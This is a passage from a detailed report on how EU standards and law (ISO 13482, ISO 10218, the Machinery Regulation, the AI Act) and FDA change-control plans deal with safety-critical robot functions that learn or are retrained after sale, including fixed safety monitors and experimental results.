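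A wrong decision is thus one more hazard for the designer to reduce in the usual order. In the draft of the next edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), the clause on autonomous decisions has the same subheadings as the clause on the robot's shape: safe design, safeguards, information for users, and verification. A designer can make wrong decisions rarer or less harmful. Reducing the harm is often easier to demonstrate, for example by limiting the robot's lifting strength so that it cannot pick up a pan it has failed to recognise.

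BSI's *Robotics. Application of ISO 13482. Safety-related test methods* describes a companion report, ISO/TR 23482-1, whose guidelines include tests for the reliability of autonomous decisions. A test result applies to the software that was in the robot during the test. The manufacturer can repeat the test for a retrained version, as in case C, but hardly for every robot that adapts to its owner's flat. A second companion report from ISO explains how autonomy affects the risk assessment, with examples that include a high-risk and a low-risk servant robot.

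Homes are harder to assess than factory cells because the manufacturer controls so little of them. In a factory, an integrator can decide where the fence goes, who may enter and what is on the floor, and the employer can train the staff. A home robot has to work around rugs, stairs, pets, visitors and small children, and the furniture may be moved. A care facility has staff, but its residents may be unsteady or may not understand what the robot is about to do.

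The standard walking speeds also suit these people less well. Designers normally take them from ISO 13855, a standard on where to place protective devices. The draft of ISO 13482 refers to that standard, but adds in a footnote that designers should consider whether its data suit the robot's users, "especially for elderly people and children". For the robot in the example above, before its update, the safe distance grows from 1.4 to 1.85 metres if a child runs towards it at 2.5 metres per second. Many hallways are narrower than that, so a robot that kept this distance from everyone would be stopped for much of the day.

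Service robots therefore have to allow some contact. The scope of the current edition of ISO 13482 states that no exhaustive and internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits for collisions existed in 2014. The draft defines "allowed contact" as any contact with the robot that the manufacturer permits, and includes sections on collisions, physical contact and force control.

Learning after sale is more attractive in a home than in a factory, because no manufacturer can prepare a robot for every home in advance. It is also harder to foresee what a robot will learn in a home.

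### The revision of ISO 13482

The second edition of ISO 13482 will replace the 2014 edition and broaden its scope to service robots in both personal and professional use, whether stationary, mobile or worn on the body. The committee has removed the clauses on robots that carry people and added clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and robots that use lifts. Wearable robots, such as powered supports for the legs or back, have their own detailed clause. The draft excludes flying robots, robots that travel faster than 20 kilometres per hour, and cleaning robots and lawn mowers that have their own standards.

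For learned safety functions, the draft's most relevant addition may be an annex on the performance of safety functions. The annex is normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard must follow it too. ISO 10218-2 puts its list of functions and default levels in an informative annex, which is not binding. The draft has little on decisions, however. Its clause on autonomous decisions takes up about a page, compared with about eight for robot motion, and machine learning does not appear in any heading in the contents.

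National standards bodies voted on the draft between August and November 2024. ISO registered a final version for formal approval in July 2025 and still listed it as unpublished in June 2026. Two annexes link the draft's clauses to European law, one to the 2006 directive and the other to the Machinery Regulation, so CEN evidently intends to offer it for citation under the new law.

### Nineteen months without a citation

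The new ISO 10218 came out in February 2025, but manufacturers could not rely on it for a presumption of conformity until September 2026, largely because of an EU court case. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had sued the Commission for free access to harmonised standards. On 5 March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in their favour (case C-588/21 P) because a standard becomes part of EU law once the Commission cites it, and citizens must be able to read the law.

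ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, sell copies of their standards. Both sued, arguing among other things that free access infringed their copyright, according to IBF Solutions' *Current developments regarding ISO and IEC standards in the EU Official Journal*. CEN and its sister organisation for electrical standards, CENELEC, offered the Commission no standards from March 2024. They resumed in October with purely European standards, but those based on ISO or IEC texts stayed blocked.

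This affected a large share of the standards cited for machinery. Wohnsland, Cami and Dourado (2025), in *CEN & CENELEC Update*, put the share based on ISO and IEC standards at about 49 per cent. IBF Solutions counts just under a quarter, perhaps because it identifies them by the letters in their titles. Compliance checks were another obstacle besides copyright. Consultants carry out these checks for the Commission before it cites a standard, and 198 of the 243 assessments in the year to March 2025 found a lack of compliance, although often over minor issues. ISO 10218 had already passed this check in 2024, after what Umbreit called a great deal of effort.

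The Commission and ISO reached an agreement in October 2025, and CEN resumed submitting ISO-based standards. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* cited both parts of ISO 10218 on 7 September 2026, together with a new edition of ISO 13855. It did not change the status of ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition is also on the directive's list.

The same decision repeals that whole list from 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation takes over. The new ISO 10218 therefore gives a presumption of conformity for four and a half months, unless the Commission cites it again under the regulation. The Commission probably will, because in April 2026 it told its expert group that it would carry over the vast majority of existing standards, according to CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026), a summary by the construction equipment industry's association. At that time, the Commission expected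 to publish the first batch by September, but by 21 October, IBF Solutions' *New Machinery Regulation* gave the expected date as the end of the year.

A new citation may cover less than the old one. CEN and CENELEC are comparing each standard with the requirements that the regulation added or changed, including those on AI. Where a standard does not cover one of these requirements, the Commission will cite the standard with a restriction. In October 2026, the Commission showed the expert group example restrictions for a standard on two-roll mills, which process plastics and rubber. One of them concerned section 1.2.1, which contains most of the limits on learning. If ISO 10218 gets a similar restriction, an integrator who follows the standard fully would still have to show separately that a robot arm that learns meets section 1.2.1.

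For a robot arm, this mainly means more work on the technical file, but for a separately sold person detector it can make third-party assessment compulsory. At an expert-group meeting in April 2025, the chair of a CEN committee asked whether manufacturers would be exempt from this if the standards were merely late. The Commission answered that the law did not allow it, according to the minutes in the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025). A year later, the Commission described a partial relief for products with a valid certificate under the directive. They can get a supplementary certificate that covers only AI, only cybersecurity, or both, according to the draft minutes in the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

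### What the Commission has requested on learning machines

On 20 January 2025, the European Commission adopted request M/605 for CEN and CENELEC to develop standards supporting the Machinery Regulation. The Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) list new standards on machinery with self-evolving behaviour and on safety functions that rely on machine learning. A separate item on robotics covers collaborative robots, service robots and exoskeletons, and includes safety functions with self-evolving behaviour. The priority standards were due by 20 January 2026, and follow-up work is due by 20 January 2034.

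Some of the conditions help with learned detectors. The risk assessment behind a standard must, where appropriate, cover how a machine's behaviour evolves. Standards must also aim to protect people equally regardless of gender, age or height, and use data that represent the EU's population for both design and testing. A test for person detectors that used only images of adult men would be unlikely to qualify. The new standards must take account of the standards for the AI Act.

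The standards are also not allowed to define legal terms that the regulation leaves undefined, so a standards committee cannot settle what "self-evolving" means. Nor can they make conformity depend on organisational requirements, such as a management system. This restriction could be serious, because much of what keeps a retrained detector safe is organisational, such as who approves a new version, who collects reports of missed people, and who decides to go back to the old version. A standard can still require each version to pass a test.

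Progress has been slow. At the April 2025 meeting, nine months before the first deadline, the representative of CEN and CENELEC was not aware of any machinery committee working specifically on AI, and suggested that this might be because few machines seemed to use AI-based safety systems. That may be true, but the lack of a standard may also make manufacturers reluctant to build such systems. The notified bodies did have a working group on AI safety features by then.

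There is little sign that this has changed. IBF Solutions reported that not all the priority standards were in place by the January 2026 deadline. For cybersecurity, another new subject in the regulation, CENELEC has a draft standard, EN 50742, which had completed its public inquiry by February 2026 and was due for publication in October. The April 2026 minutes list no equivalent for AI and record stakeholders' concern that existing standards cover AI only in part. A robot arm sold when the regulation takes effect will be seven years old if the committees take until the 2034 deadline.

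## The view that limits fixed at sale are enough

A manufacturer can avoid the need for the missing standards by excluding learning from the safety functions. A conventional safety system, which does not change after the assessment, keeps the machine's speed, force, working space and distance from people within set limits. What the machine learns within those limits then needs no certificate, because no decision it makes can take it outside them.

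On this view, every learning machine should follow the model of case A. The manufacturer can retrain the grasping program every week, or let it learn on site, and the assessment stays valid because it does not depend on the program. The part that protects people is small and fixed, so engineers can test it and calculate its failure rate with long-established methods. The design also fits section 1.2.1's ban on hazardous changes, as long as the learning program cannot alter the safety system.

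ISO's committee on machinery safety states this view most clearly. In its technical report *Safety of machinery* (ISO/TR 22100-5, 2021), the committee concludes that the usual method of risk assessment can "completely" address the risks of AI in machinery if the manufacturer has set the limits of use beforehand. Among researchers, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues call learned controllers black boxes that need "external safety mechanisms" (*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, 2025).

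In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens (2026) took a similar approach, surrounding a walking robot with certified safety components. They left the robot's own obstacle detection out of the safety argument because nobody had shown that it was reliable or independent of the rest of the robot. They also found that the approach breaks down at one point, because the robot has to keep balancing after it stops.

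### What ISO/TR 22100-5 covers

One example in the ISO report is a herbicide sprayer that uses cameras to distinguish weeds from crops, so that each nozzle releases only what its patch of ground needs. Older machines spray the whole field. If the model mistakes a crop plant for a weed, the machine sprays a spot that an older one would have sprayed anyway, and the operator sits in a protected cab in both cases. ISO sees no need for further safety measures.

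A laser cutter from the manufacturer TRUMPF is closer to the problem of change after sale. It lifts finished parts out of a metal sheet with suction cups and 180 pins, and when a part sticks, it tries another way. Data from successful attempts go to a central system, which shares what was learned with all machines of the same type. The cutters therefore keep changing on customers' premises. ISO again requires nothing new, because guards keep people away from the cutting table however the pins move.

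The harder example is a driverless vehicle that chooses its own routes through areas where people work. ISO lists the added risks, including higher speeds, sudden turns and driving where there is too little clearance. The remedies are conventional: sensors that detect bystanders and slow or stop the vehicle, a detection field that adapts to the vehicle's speed, or a speed limit so low that contact does no harm.

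One entry in ISO's comparison poses a problem for this view. Brake wear is predictable on fixed routes but only partly predictable when AI chooses the route and speed. A vehicle that has learned to brake late and hard may wear out its brakes early, and its stopping distance then becomes longer than the engineer assumed when sizing the detection field. The limits haven't changed, but the machine has become less able to keep within them. Regular brake tests would solve this, but someone has to think of them at the time of sale.

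ISO's conclusion is also narrower than the word "completely" suggests. The report does not apply to AI designed to act beyond specified limits with unpredictable effects, or to safety systems that use AI, such as sensors. It therefore supports case A but does not settle cases B, C and D.

The technical report is only guidance, but its approach may become part of a harmonised standard. ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing and reducing the risks of machinery, is being revised. In March 2025, IBF Solutions wrote that the draft of the new edition includes the report's contents and deals with the "unintended, self-developing behaviour of AI" under risk assessment. The new edition would become a harmonised standard if the Commission cited it, but each manufacturer would still have to choose the limits for its own machine.

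### How a fixed monitor works

Engineers call the basic design the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has to trust, a simple controller that can keep the system safe, and a monitor that switches control between them. The design was originally a way to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system was running, so it was meant from early on to allow changes after sale. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor can also return control to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable.

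For a robot arm, the simple controller may do no more than brake. The monitor that Römer and colleagues built works in this way:

1. The learned controller proposes the next few movements.
2. The monitor takes the first short piece of that motion and adds a full stop to the end of it.
3. It calculates all the space the arm could occupy during this motion, and all the space a person could reach in the same time, allowing for sensor delay and measurement error.
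4. If the two regions do not overlap while the arm is moving, the arm carries out the short piece, and the monitor stores the stop that follows it.
5. If they do overlap, the arm carries out the stop that the monitor stored in the previous round.

The monitor can repeat this up to a thousand times a second. The safety proof is by induction. The arm begins in a safe state, and in each round it either gets a new stop that the monitor has checked or has to use the old one, so it always has a safe way to stop. A variant for tasks that involve touching people allows contact as long as the arm's energy stays below an injury limit.

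The learned controller may change freely because the proof does not depend on what it does. The proof holds only if people move no faster than the assumed speed, the sensors locate them within a known error, the arm follows its planned path closely, and standing still is safe.

Other monitors correct the proposed movement instead of stopping it. Suppose *h* is the distance to an obstacle minus a safety margin. The monitor then picks the command closest to the proposed one that satisfies

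d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*k* × *h*

where *k* is a constant that the designer sets. With *k* at 2 per second, the arm may approach at 1 metre per second when *h* is 0.5 metres, at 0.2 metres per second when *h* is 0.1 metres, and not at all when *h* reaches zero. Engineers call such a rule a control barrier function.

### Strict and looser versions

In its strict form, the view keeps machine learning out of safety functions entirely. A looser form accepts a learned safety function if its parameters are frozen at sale, on the reasoning that a frozen detector is also a fixed thing that someone can test. The two forms treat the four robot arms differently:

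| Case | Strict form | Looser form |
|---|---|---|
| A: fixed scanner, learning arm | Yes, if something fixed enforces the limits on speed and load | Yes, on the same condition |
| B: frozen detector | No | Yes, if the tests are good enough |
| C: detector with a later update | No | Yes for the version sold; the update needs its own approval |
| D: detector that learns on site | No | No |

A manufacturer can satisfy the strict form in cases B to D by adding a laser scanner that protects people by itself. The camera could then slow the arm early, so that the scanner rarely has to stop it. But the scanner will also stop the arm for a passing trolley, and avoiding such stops is a main reason to want a learned detector. The Machinery Regulation lists learned safety components among the products manufacturers may sell, so it does not adopt the strict form.

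Aviation is close to the looser form of this view. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) told the trade publisher Halldale that its current proposal does not allow AI systems to learn during operations in certified environments. Developers are to train the model offline and introduce new versions through controlled, documented changes, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Under its 2024 guidance, EASA will at first accept no machine learning in items at the two most critical assurance levels for aircraft.

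These rules are not yet binding. The proposal dates from November 2025, and a second proposal has to connect it to existing aviation law. EASA (2026) still presented it as a proposal in a paper for a September 2026 conference. Draft guidance that EASA (2026) published for comment in June extends to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to operations with no human present. The extension need not loosen the restriction, because a developer can finish this training before approval and then freeze the model.

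The comparison only partly supports the limits view. EASA wants learning to stop before a system enters service, which counts against case D, but it does not consider outer limits enough. It also asks for evidence about the model itself, such as whether the training data represent the conditions of use and how the model performs on data it was not trained on.

A project at the German Aerospace Center combines a learned model with a fixed safeguard. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes collision-avoidance software that tells pilots which way to turn or climb. The full table of correct advice is too large for onboard computers, so a neural network replaces it. The researchers compared the network with every entry in simplified versions of the table and stored the entries it got wrong in a smaller table. In flight, the software checks the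 smaller table first and uses the network only if the situation is not there. In the best designs, the network got at least 97 per cent of the entries right, and the smaller table corrected the rest.

This works because the right answer for every entry is known, but nobody has a table of correct answers for every possible camera image of a factory floor. The small table also lists the errors of one particular network, so retraining that network would make the table out of date.

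### What experiments have found

Most of the recent experiments used monitors around controllers that turn camera images, and often a written instruction, directly into movements. Römer and colleagues tested theirs on a real arm in three tasks: sorting blocks while a person took other blocks from the same table, taking a block from a person's hand, and putting a forkful of food into a mouth, which in the measured runs was a hole in a printed face.

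Without the monitor, the arm broke the safety rule 56 per cent of the time, and at least once in every run. Breaking the rule means that the arm could have hit someone while moving too fast, not that it did. With the monitor, it never broke the rule and completed 80 per cent of the tasks, compared with 79 per cent without it.

The results were worse in simulation, where average success fell from 91 per cent to about 70 per cent. Nearly all of this drop also occurred with the monitor turned off. It was probably caused by the software that converts the controller's commands into joint movements, and a manufacturer might be able to improve that software.

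How the monitor intervenes matters more. In the sorting task, the arm completed only 43 per cent of the runs with a control barrier function, because the function pushed it aside into positions absent from the learned controller's training. Braking along the planned path avoids this problem, but it works better when the obstacle is a person, who will usually move on, than when it is a box left in the way. The researchers leave such stationary obstacles to future work.

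*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reports a similar result from 18 runs with a real robot. The robot reached its goal in 61.1 per cent of runs with or without the monitor, but collisions fell from 27.8 per cent without it to none with it. With so few runs, the true collision rate with the monitor could still be as high as about 15 per cent. In one run the tracking system gave the robot a wrong position, but the robot still avoided the obstacles because the monitor did not use that sensor.

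Moving hazards were harder in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026). The monitor there cut collisions by more than half, at little apparent cost to the task, but left them at 27 per cent:

| Experiment | Without monitor | With monitor | Task success, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues, real arm | Rule broken 56% of the time | 0% | 79%, 80% |
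| *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* | Collisions in 27.8% of runs | 0% | 61.1%, 61.1% |
| *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* | Collisions in 65.6% of runs | 27.3% | 62.9%, 61.4% |

*VLSA* (2025) also reports a large but incomplete improvement. A layer based on a control barrier function raised the share of runs without a collision from 18.7 to 77.9 per cent when the arm could move its gripper but not turn it, and from 17.1 to 68.9 per cent when it could do both.

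Such differences arise partly from how the monitor gets its position data. Römer and colleagues assume that these data give people's positions to within a fixed error. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests learned filters. When these used camera images, 46 to 72 per cent of runs in the two collision-avoidance tasks still ended in a collision. A monitor with fixed rules has the same weakness if it relies on a neural network to locate people, which puts the manufacturer back in case B, both legally and technically.

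None of these prototypes has nearly enough evidence behind it to serve as a safety function. The 30 monitored sorting runs total roughly a quarter of an hour, whereas performance level d allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. The proof behind the monitor is stronger evidence than the test runs, but it holds only if the sensors, computer and brakes work as it assumes. Manufacturers can already buy certified laser scanners and brakes that meet those assumptions, so the strict form is practical for many factory arms today.

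### Dangerous objects and wrong actions

A monitor that measures distance and speed cannot detect what the arm is holding. When the arm took a block from a person's hand, Römer and colleagues limited the impact energy to 0.265 joules if the hand could move away and 0.014 joules if the gripper might clamp it. In the feeding task, where the fork might hit an eye, the limit was only 0.001 joules. Energy grows with the square of speed, so the same arm would have to move about 16 times more slowly to meet the eye limit than the free-hand limit. The researchers could set the right value because they knew the task beforehand. If a robot learns to pick up new tools, its manufacturer has to apply the lowest limit all the time or find a reliable way to recognise the tool.

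Some actions are dangerous even when a robot moves slowly and stays within its permitted space. For example, a robot that tends an oven could put a sealed container inside it. Contact is also hard to monitor, because the arm has to touch the part it picks up but nothing else. In one group of simulated tasks in *VLPSA* (2026), the success rate fell because the arm kept trying to pick up an object that the monitor blocked it from touching.

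*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) proposes a way round this. The filter identifies the object the learned controller is attending to, treats it as the target and stops protecting it. This makes the arm more useful, but the filter is no longer independent of the controller, and the view depends on that independence. If the controller mistakes a worker's hand for the part, the filter stops protecting the hand.

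Defenders of fixed limits can reasonably reply that the limits in a risk assessment have always included intended use as well as distance and speed, so a manufacturer can specify that the arm handles only steel brackets. The manufacturer can also make some wrong actions physically impossible, for example with an interlock that keeps the oven off until a pressure sensor has checked the load. These measures may be enough in a factory, where the employer controls what goes into the bin.

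Such limits are harder to enforce when the surroundings are less orderly. A simple device can enforce "no faster than 250 millimetres per second", but "pick up only brackets" requires recognising brackets, which usually takes a learned model. Attempts to teach a filter such rules are at an early stage. With the learned filters that worked from images, the robot carried out actions in the required order in only 50 to 80 per cent of runs. For a home robot with hundreds of possible tasks, nobody could list every wrong action in advance.

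### Robots that fall when they stop

The proof also assumes that a machine is safe when it stands still. This is true of an arm bolted to the floor, and cutting the power is the surest way to stop one. But a two-legged robot that loses power while walking falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap".

The test robot, a Unitree G1, carried small cubes between two stations in a space of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain watched the open side, and a certified safety controller sent the stop signal by radio. The light curtain, controller and radio link can all reach the highest performance level. In a comparable fixed machine, the stop signal goes to a pair of switches that cut the power, with about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours. The walking robot's stop depends instead on the software that keeps it balanced,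 which has no known failure rate.

A faster stop is not always safer, because a robot that halts too abruptly may topple. If it has one foot in the air, it must first put the foot down. The mechanical stop took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds, and the whole chain took up to about 1.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.76 metres in 1.1 seconds, which is more than the depth of the robot's workspace. The engineers cut the radio link in four different ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced standstill every time, which is encouraging but does not establish a failure rate.

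The strict form fails for such a robot if the balancing software is learned, because that software is then part of the safety function. Each retrained version may stop the robot differently, as in case C. A manufacturer can go back to physical separation and keep people farther away than the robot can fall, but this removes much of the reason for building a robot that walks among workers. Ding and colleagues also mention a learned monitor that predicts whether the robot can still stop safely and acts before it loses that ability. The monitor may reduce the risk, but the probability it gives is not a certifiable failure rate.

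Existing standards leave a gap for self-balancing industrial robots. According to the proposal for a new standard submitted to ISO, the standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of robots moving around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial workplaces. ISO's *Robotics*, the committee draft of ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap by covering industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". The committee therefore starts from the fact that removing power may not make the robot safe.

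The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It also leaves out loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as molten metal and acids, so it will not solve the problem of what the robot is holding. A second part, on complete applications, is planned.

Work on the standard began in July 2025 and should take three years, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting. In January 2026, a project began to adopt it as a European standard, according to the German standards body DIN. If work stays on schedule, the standard will be ready about a year and a half after the Machinery Regulation takes effect. Until then, a manufacturer that wants to sell a walking robot for use near people has to show by its own methods that the robot can stop without falling.

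## The view that planned changes can be approved in advance

Fixed limits are of little use when the learned part is what protects people, as in cases C and D. Supporters of a second view accept that this part will change and want the original assessment to cover the changes. Before sale, the manufacturer writes down which changes it intends to make, how it will test each new version, and what results that version must achieve. A notified body, or the manufacturer itself, assesses this plan together with the machine. A later version that stays within the plan and passes its tests needs no new assessment.

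The practical argument is that assessments take time and money. A manufacturer that has to repeat one for every retrained detector will retrain less often, and known weaknesses will stay in machines in use longer.

Supporters can also point out that assessments already cover ranges. An engineer who approves an arm for loads up to 10 kilograms does not test every load, because the heaviest is the worst case. Nobody can identify a worst case among retrained networks, so no single test covers them all. The plan therefore has to specify tests that every new version must pass, and the assessor approves those tests without seeing the versions.

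### The three conditions for a substantial modification

The Machinery Regulation leaves room for this view in Article 3(16). The European Union defines a substantial modification there as a physical or digital change, after sale or first use, that meets three conditions:

1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
2. The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
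3. Dealing with it requires a particular kind of protective measure. This is either a guard or protective device that makes it necessary to modify the existing safety control system, or an extra measure to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

A planned change does not meet the first condition, so it is never a substantial modification, however much it affects safety. The manufacturer should already have dealt with its risks in the original assessment.

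The article does not specify how precisely the manufacturer must plan or where it must record the plan. A sentence in the risk assessment such as "the detector will be retrained from time to time" might be enough to show that the manufacturer foresaw the retraining. The wording also allows a stricter reading, under which the manufacturer must have foreseen the particular change and its effect on safety. Only the stricter reading gives workers much protection.

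### A dangerous update that escapes the definition

In case C, the retrained detector took 0.2 seconds longer to report a person, which increased the safe distance from 1.40 to 1.92 metres. If the manufacturer designed the arm for the longer reaction time from the start, the update is a planned change. Otherwise, the arm now stops too late, and the update meets the first two conditions.

Whether the update meets the third condition depends on the repair. The manufacturer could slow the arm down or make it start braking at 1.92 metres. Either repair changes only settings and adds no guard or protective device, so the update would not be a substantial modification. If the only solution is a laser scanner wired into the safety controller, the update probably is a substantial modification. Adding a plain fence that requires no change to the controller probably would not make it one.

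This condition makes sense for a press fitted with a stronger motor, which may then need new guards. It works badly for learned detectors, since most of their faults have a software remedy. Suppose a retrained version misses twice as many crouching workers as the old one. The manufacturer can fix this by retraining again or restoring the old version, so the update can make the arm much more dangerous without requiring a new assessment. An authority might argue that such a poor detector needs a scanner beside it, but it would have to establish this case by case.

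If the manufacturer has reason to believe that a machine it sold does not conform, it must still immediately correct, withdraw or recall the machine, and must inform the authorities if the machine presents a risk. But those duties begin when somebody notices the problem, and by then people may have been working next to the arm for weeks.

### When no person makes the change

Article 18 gives the manufacturer's duties to anyone who makes a substantial modification. That person must carry out a new conformity assessment, with a notified body where Annex I requires one. In an installation of several machines, the duties can be limited to the machines the change affects. Non-professional users who modify their own machines for their own use are exempt.

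A factory that retrains the detector on its own images, and has to add a scanner as a result, would therefore legally become the arm's manufacturer. It would need a technical file for a neural network that another company designed, and that company may not want to share the details.

Importers and distributors face a lower threshold. Under Article 17, they take on the manufacturer's duties if they modify a product already on the market in such a way that its compliance "might be affected", whether or not the change requires a new guard. A distributor that loads an untested detector onto a robot arm could therefore take on those duties, even though a maintenance company making the same change might not.

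Neither article fits case D, in which the detector adjusts itself overnight. The manufacturer planned for it to adapt, and if that counts as planning every adaptation, nothing the detector learns can be a substantial modification. If the plan covered only improvements, and the detector stops recognising people in dark coats so that the factory has to install a scanner, the change could meet all three conditions. But Article 18 applies to a person who carries out a modification, and nobody carried out this one. The manufacturer wrote the learning program a year earlier, and the factory only switched it on.

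A court could decide that the manufacturer made the change through its software. This seems the fairest result, since only the manufacturer could have limited what the detector learns, but the regulation does not settle the question. The only step that a person clearly carried out was when the factory installed the scanner, but it would be perverse to make the factory responsible for the whole arm because it repaired the fault.

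### How the AI Act defines the same term

Article 3(23) of the AI Act also excludes changes from the definition of a substantial modification if the provider (the Act's term for the manufacturer of an AI system) planned them in the initial conformity assessment. An unplanned change is substantial if it affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

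Article 43(4) deals with systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The Machinery Regulation has no comparable rule.

| | Machinery Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Where the change must have been planned | Not specified | In the initial conformity assessment |
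| Effect that makes an unplanned change substantial | New hazard or increased risk | Effect on compliance, or a new intended purpose |
| New protective measure needed | Yes, of a particular kind | No |
| Rule for learning after sale | None in the definition | Changes determined in advance are not substantial |

The AI Act's definition would cover the retrained detector that misses more crouching workers, if the lower accuracy affects compliance and the provider had not planned for it. Whether this will help people who work near robots depends on which AI Act requirements the Commission brings into machinery law.

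*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026), a paper by the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), traces both definitions to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules. According to the Blue Guide, a change makes a product new if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the first risk assessment, and also changes the hazard or increases the risk. Software updates can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. Even after a substantial modification, the manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on aspects the change did not affect, so a new assessment may cost less than one might expect.

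CERRE, whose project had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, is broadly sympathetic to planned changes. It warns that too wide a definition of substantial change would discourage providers from improving their systems, and recommends that the EU's AI Office publish lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial.

It also describes a case that change plans handle badly. A hospital uses four AI systems from different suppliers. The first estimates each patient's risk before an operation. The second uses this score when suggesting doses of anaesthetic, and the third uses it to decide how readily the ward alarm sounds. The fourth helps allocate beds, partly using the third system's output. The first system's supplier then retrains it on newer patient data, under a plan declared in advance, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The update is probably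 not substantial. But a given score now describes a different group of patients, so the ward alarm may perform worse although nobody has changed it.

Something similar could happen in a factory. Suppose the detector in case C also sends its distance measurements to a driverless truck from another company. The old version measured to a person's nearest hand, but the retrained version measures to the chest. The arm's manufacturer can correct the arm's allowances in the same update, but the truck gets no correction and brakes too late. A plan that covers only the arm would not reveal this problem.

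### What a notified body has to approve again

A change can fall outside Article 3(16) and still need a notified body's approval. Annex VII, which sets out type examination (module B), requires the body to approve modifications to the certified type and makes no exception for planned changes. Read literally, it requires the manufacturer in case C to return to the notified body with each retrained detector, which defeats the purpose of a plan.

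A supporter of change plans could reply that the approved type may include a range of versions. Annex VII allows something similar for products that a manufacturer makes in series but adapts to individual users, which could include some exoskeletons. The manufacturer supplies specimens that represent the range of users, and the notified body examines the measures for adapting each item. The body can also attach conditions and annexes to a certificate, which could contain a change plan. The analogy is useful, but the provision is a weak legal basis for approving retrained networks that do not exist yet, because it concerns adaptation during production and people's body sizes have known extremes.

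The manufacturer needs this approval before selling new arms with a retrained detector, but module B does not clearly require it before the manufacturer sends the same detector to arms it has already sold. The older arms could therefore get the new software with less scrutiny than the new ones.

The certificate is valid for up to five years, and the manufacturer must apply to renew it between twelve and six months before it expires. If the manufacturer misses this window, the review can lead only to an addition to the certificate, and the expiry date does not change. Renewal requires no new tests if neither the product nor the state of the art has changed. A frozen detector meets the first condition but may rarely meet the second, because machine learning advances so quickly.

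Full quality assurance (module H) suits planned changes better. The manufacturer has to tell the notified body about intended changes to its quality system, but Annex IX does not require it to report every change to a product. If the approved procedures cover retraining, the manufacturer can apparently release a new detector without asking the notified body first.

The approval has no stated expiry date, and Annex IX does not specify how often the periodic audits must take place. During unexpected visits, the body may test products to check that the quality system works. But it reviews the technical file for only one model in each category, so the assessment depends heavily on whether the auditors can recognise a good test for a learned detector. At least one auditor must have experience with the technology concerned.

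### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves plans of this kind for medical devices. It proposed the idea for AI software in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its application to sell the device. Once the agency authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application.

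The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends a plan with three parts: a description of the planned changes, an explanation of how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

In the December 2024 edition, the FDA says a plan should contain only a limited number of specific changes, each with its own test and a pass mark set in advance. The manufacturer has to explain how it will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the new version and install it, and must keep the test data separate from the training data. It compares each new version with both the original device and the version before it. If a version fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the problem, it must record the failure and not release the version. The agency also asks how the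 changes will affect one another and the rest of the device, and whether the manufacturer has criteria for going back to an earlier version.

One of the agency's hypothetical examples closely resembles case C. A hospital monitor uses a model to sound an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it to reduce false alarms, as long as the model's ability to detect real emergencies stays within a set margin of the original. In a robot arm, the false alarms would be unnecessary stops and the emergencies would be people in the arm's path.

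In the example, the retrained monitor can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this, but the plan did not include it, so the manufacturer has to submit a new application. In another example, the manufacturer of software that recommends ventilator settings makes the change it had planned but has to judge the results against a different reference from the one in the plan, so it also has to submit a new application.

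*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how developers updated Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung disease, under such a plan. The paper reports that the new version had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original device. The developers kept the patients in the test data separate from those in the training data, and checked that the new version did no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

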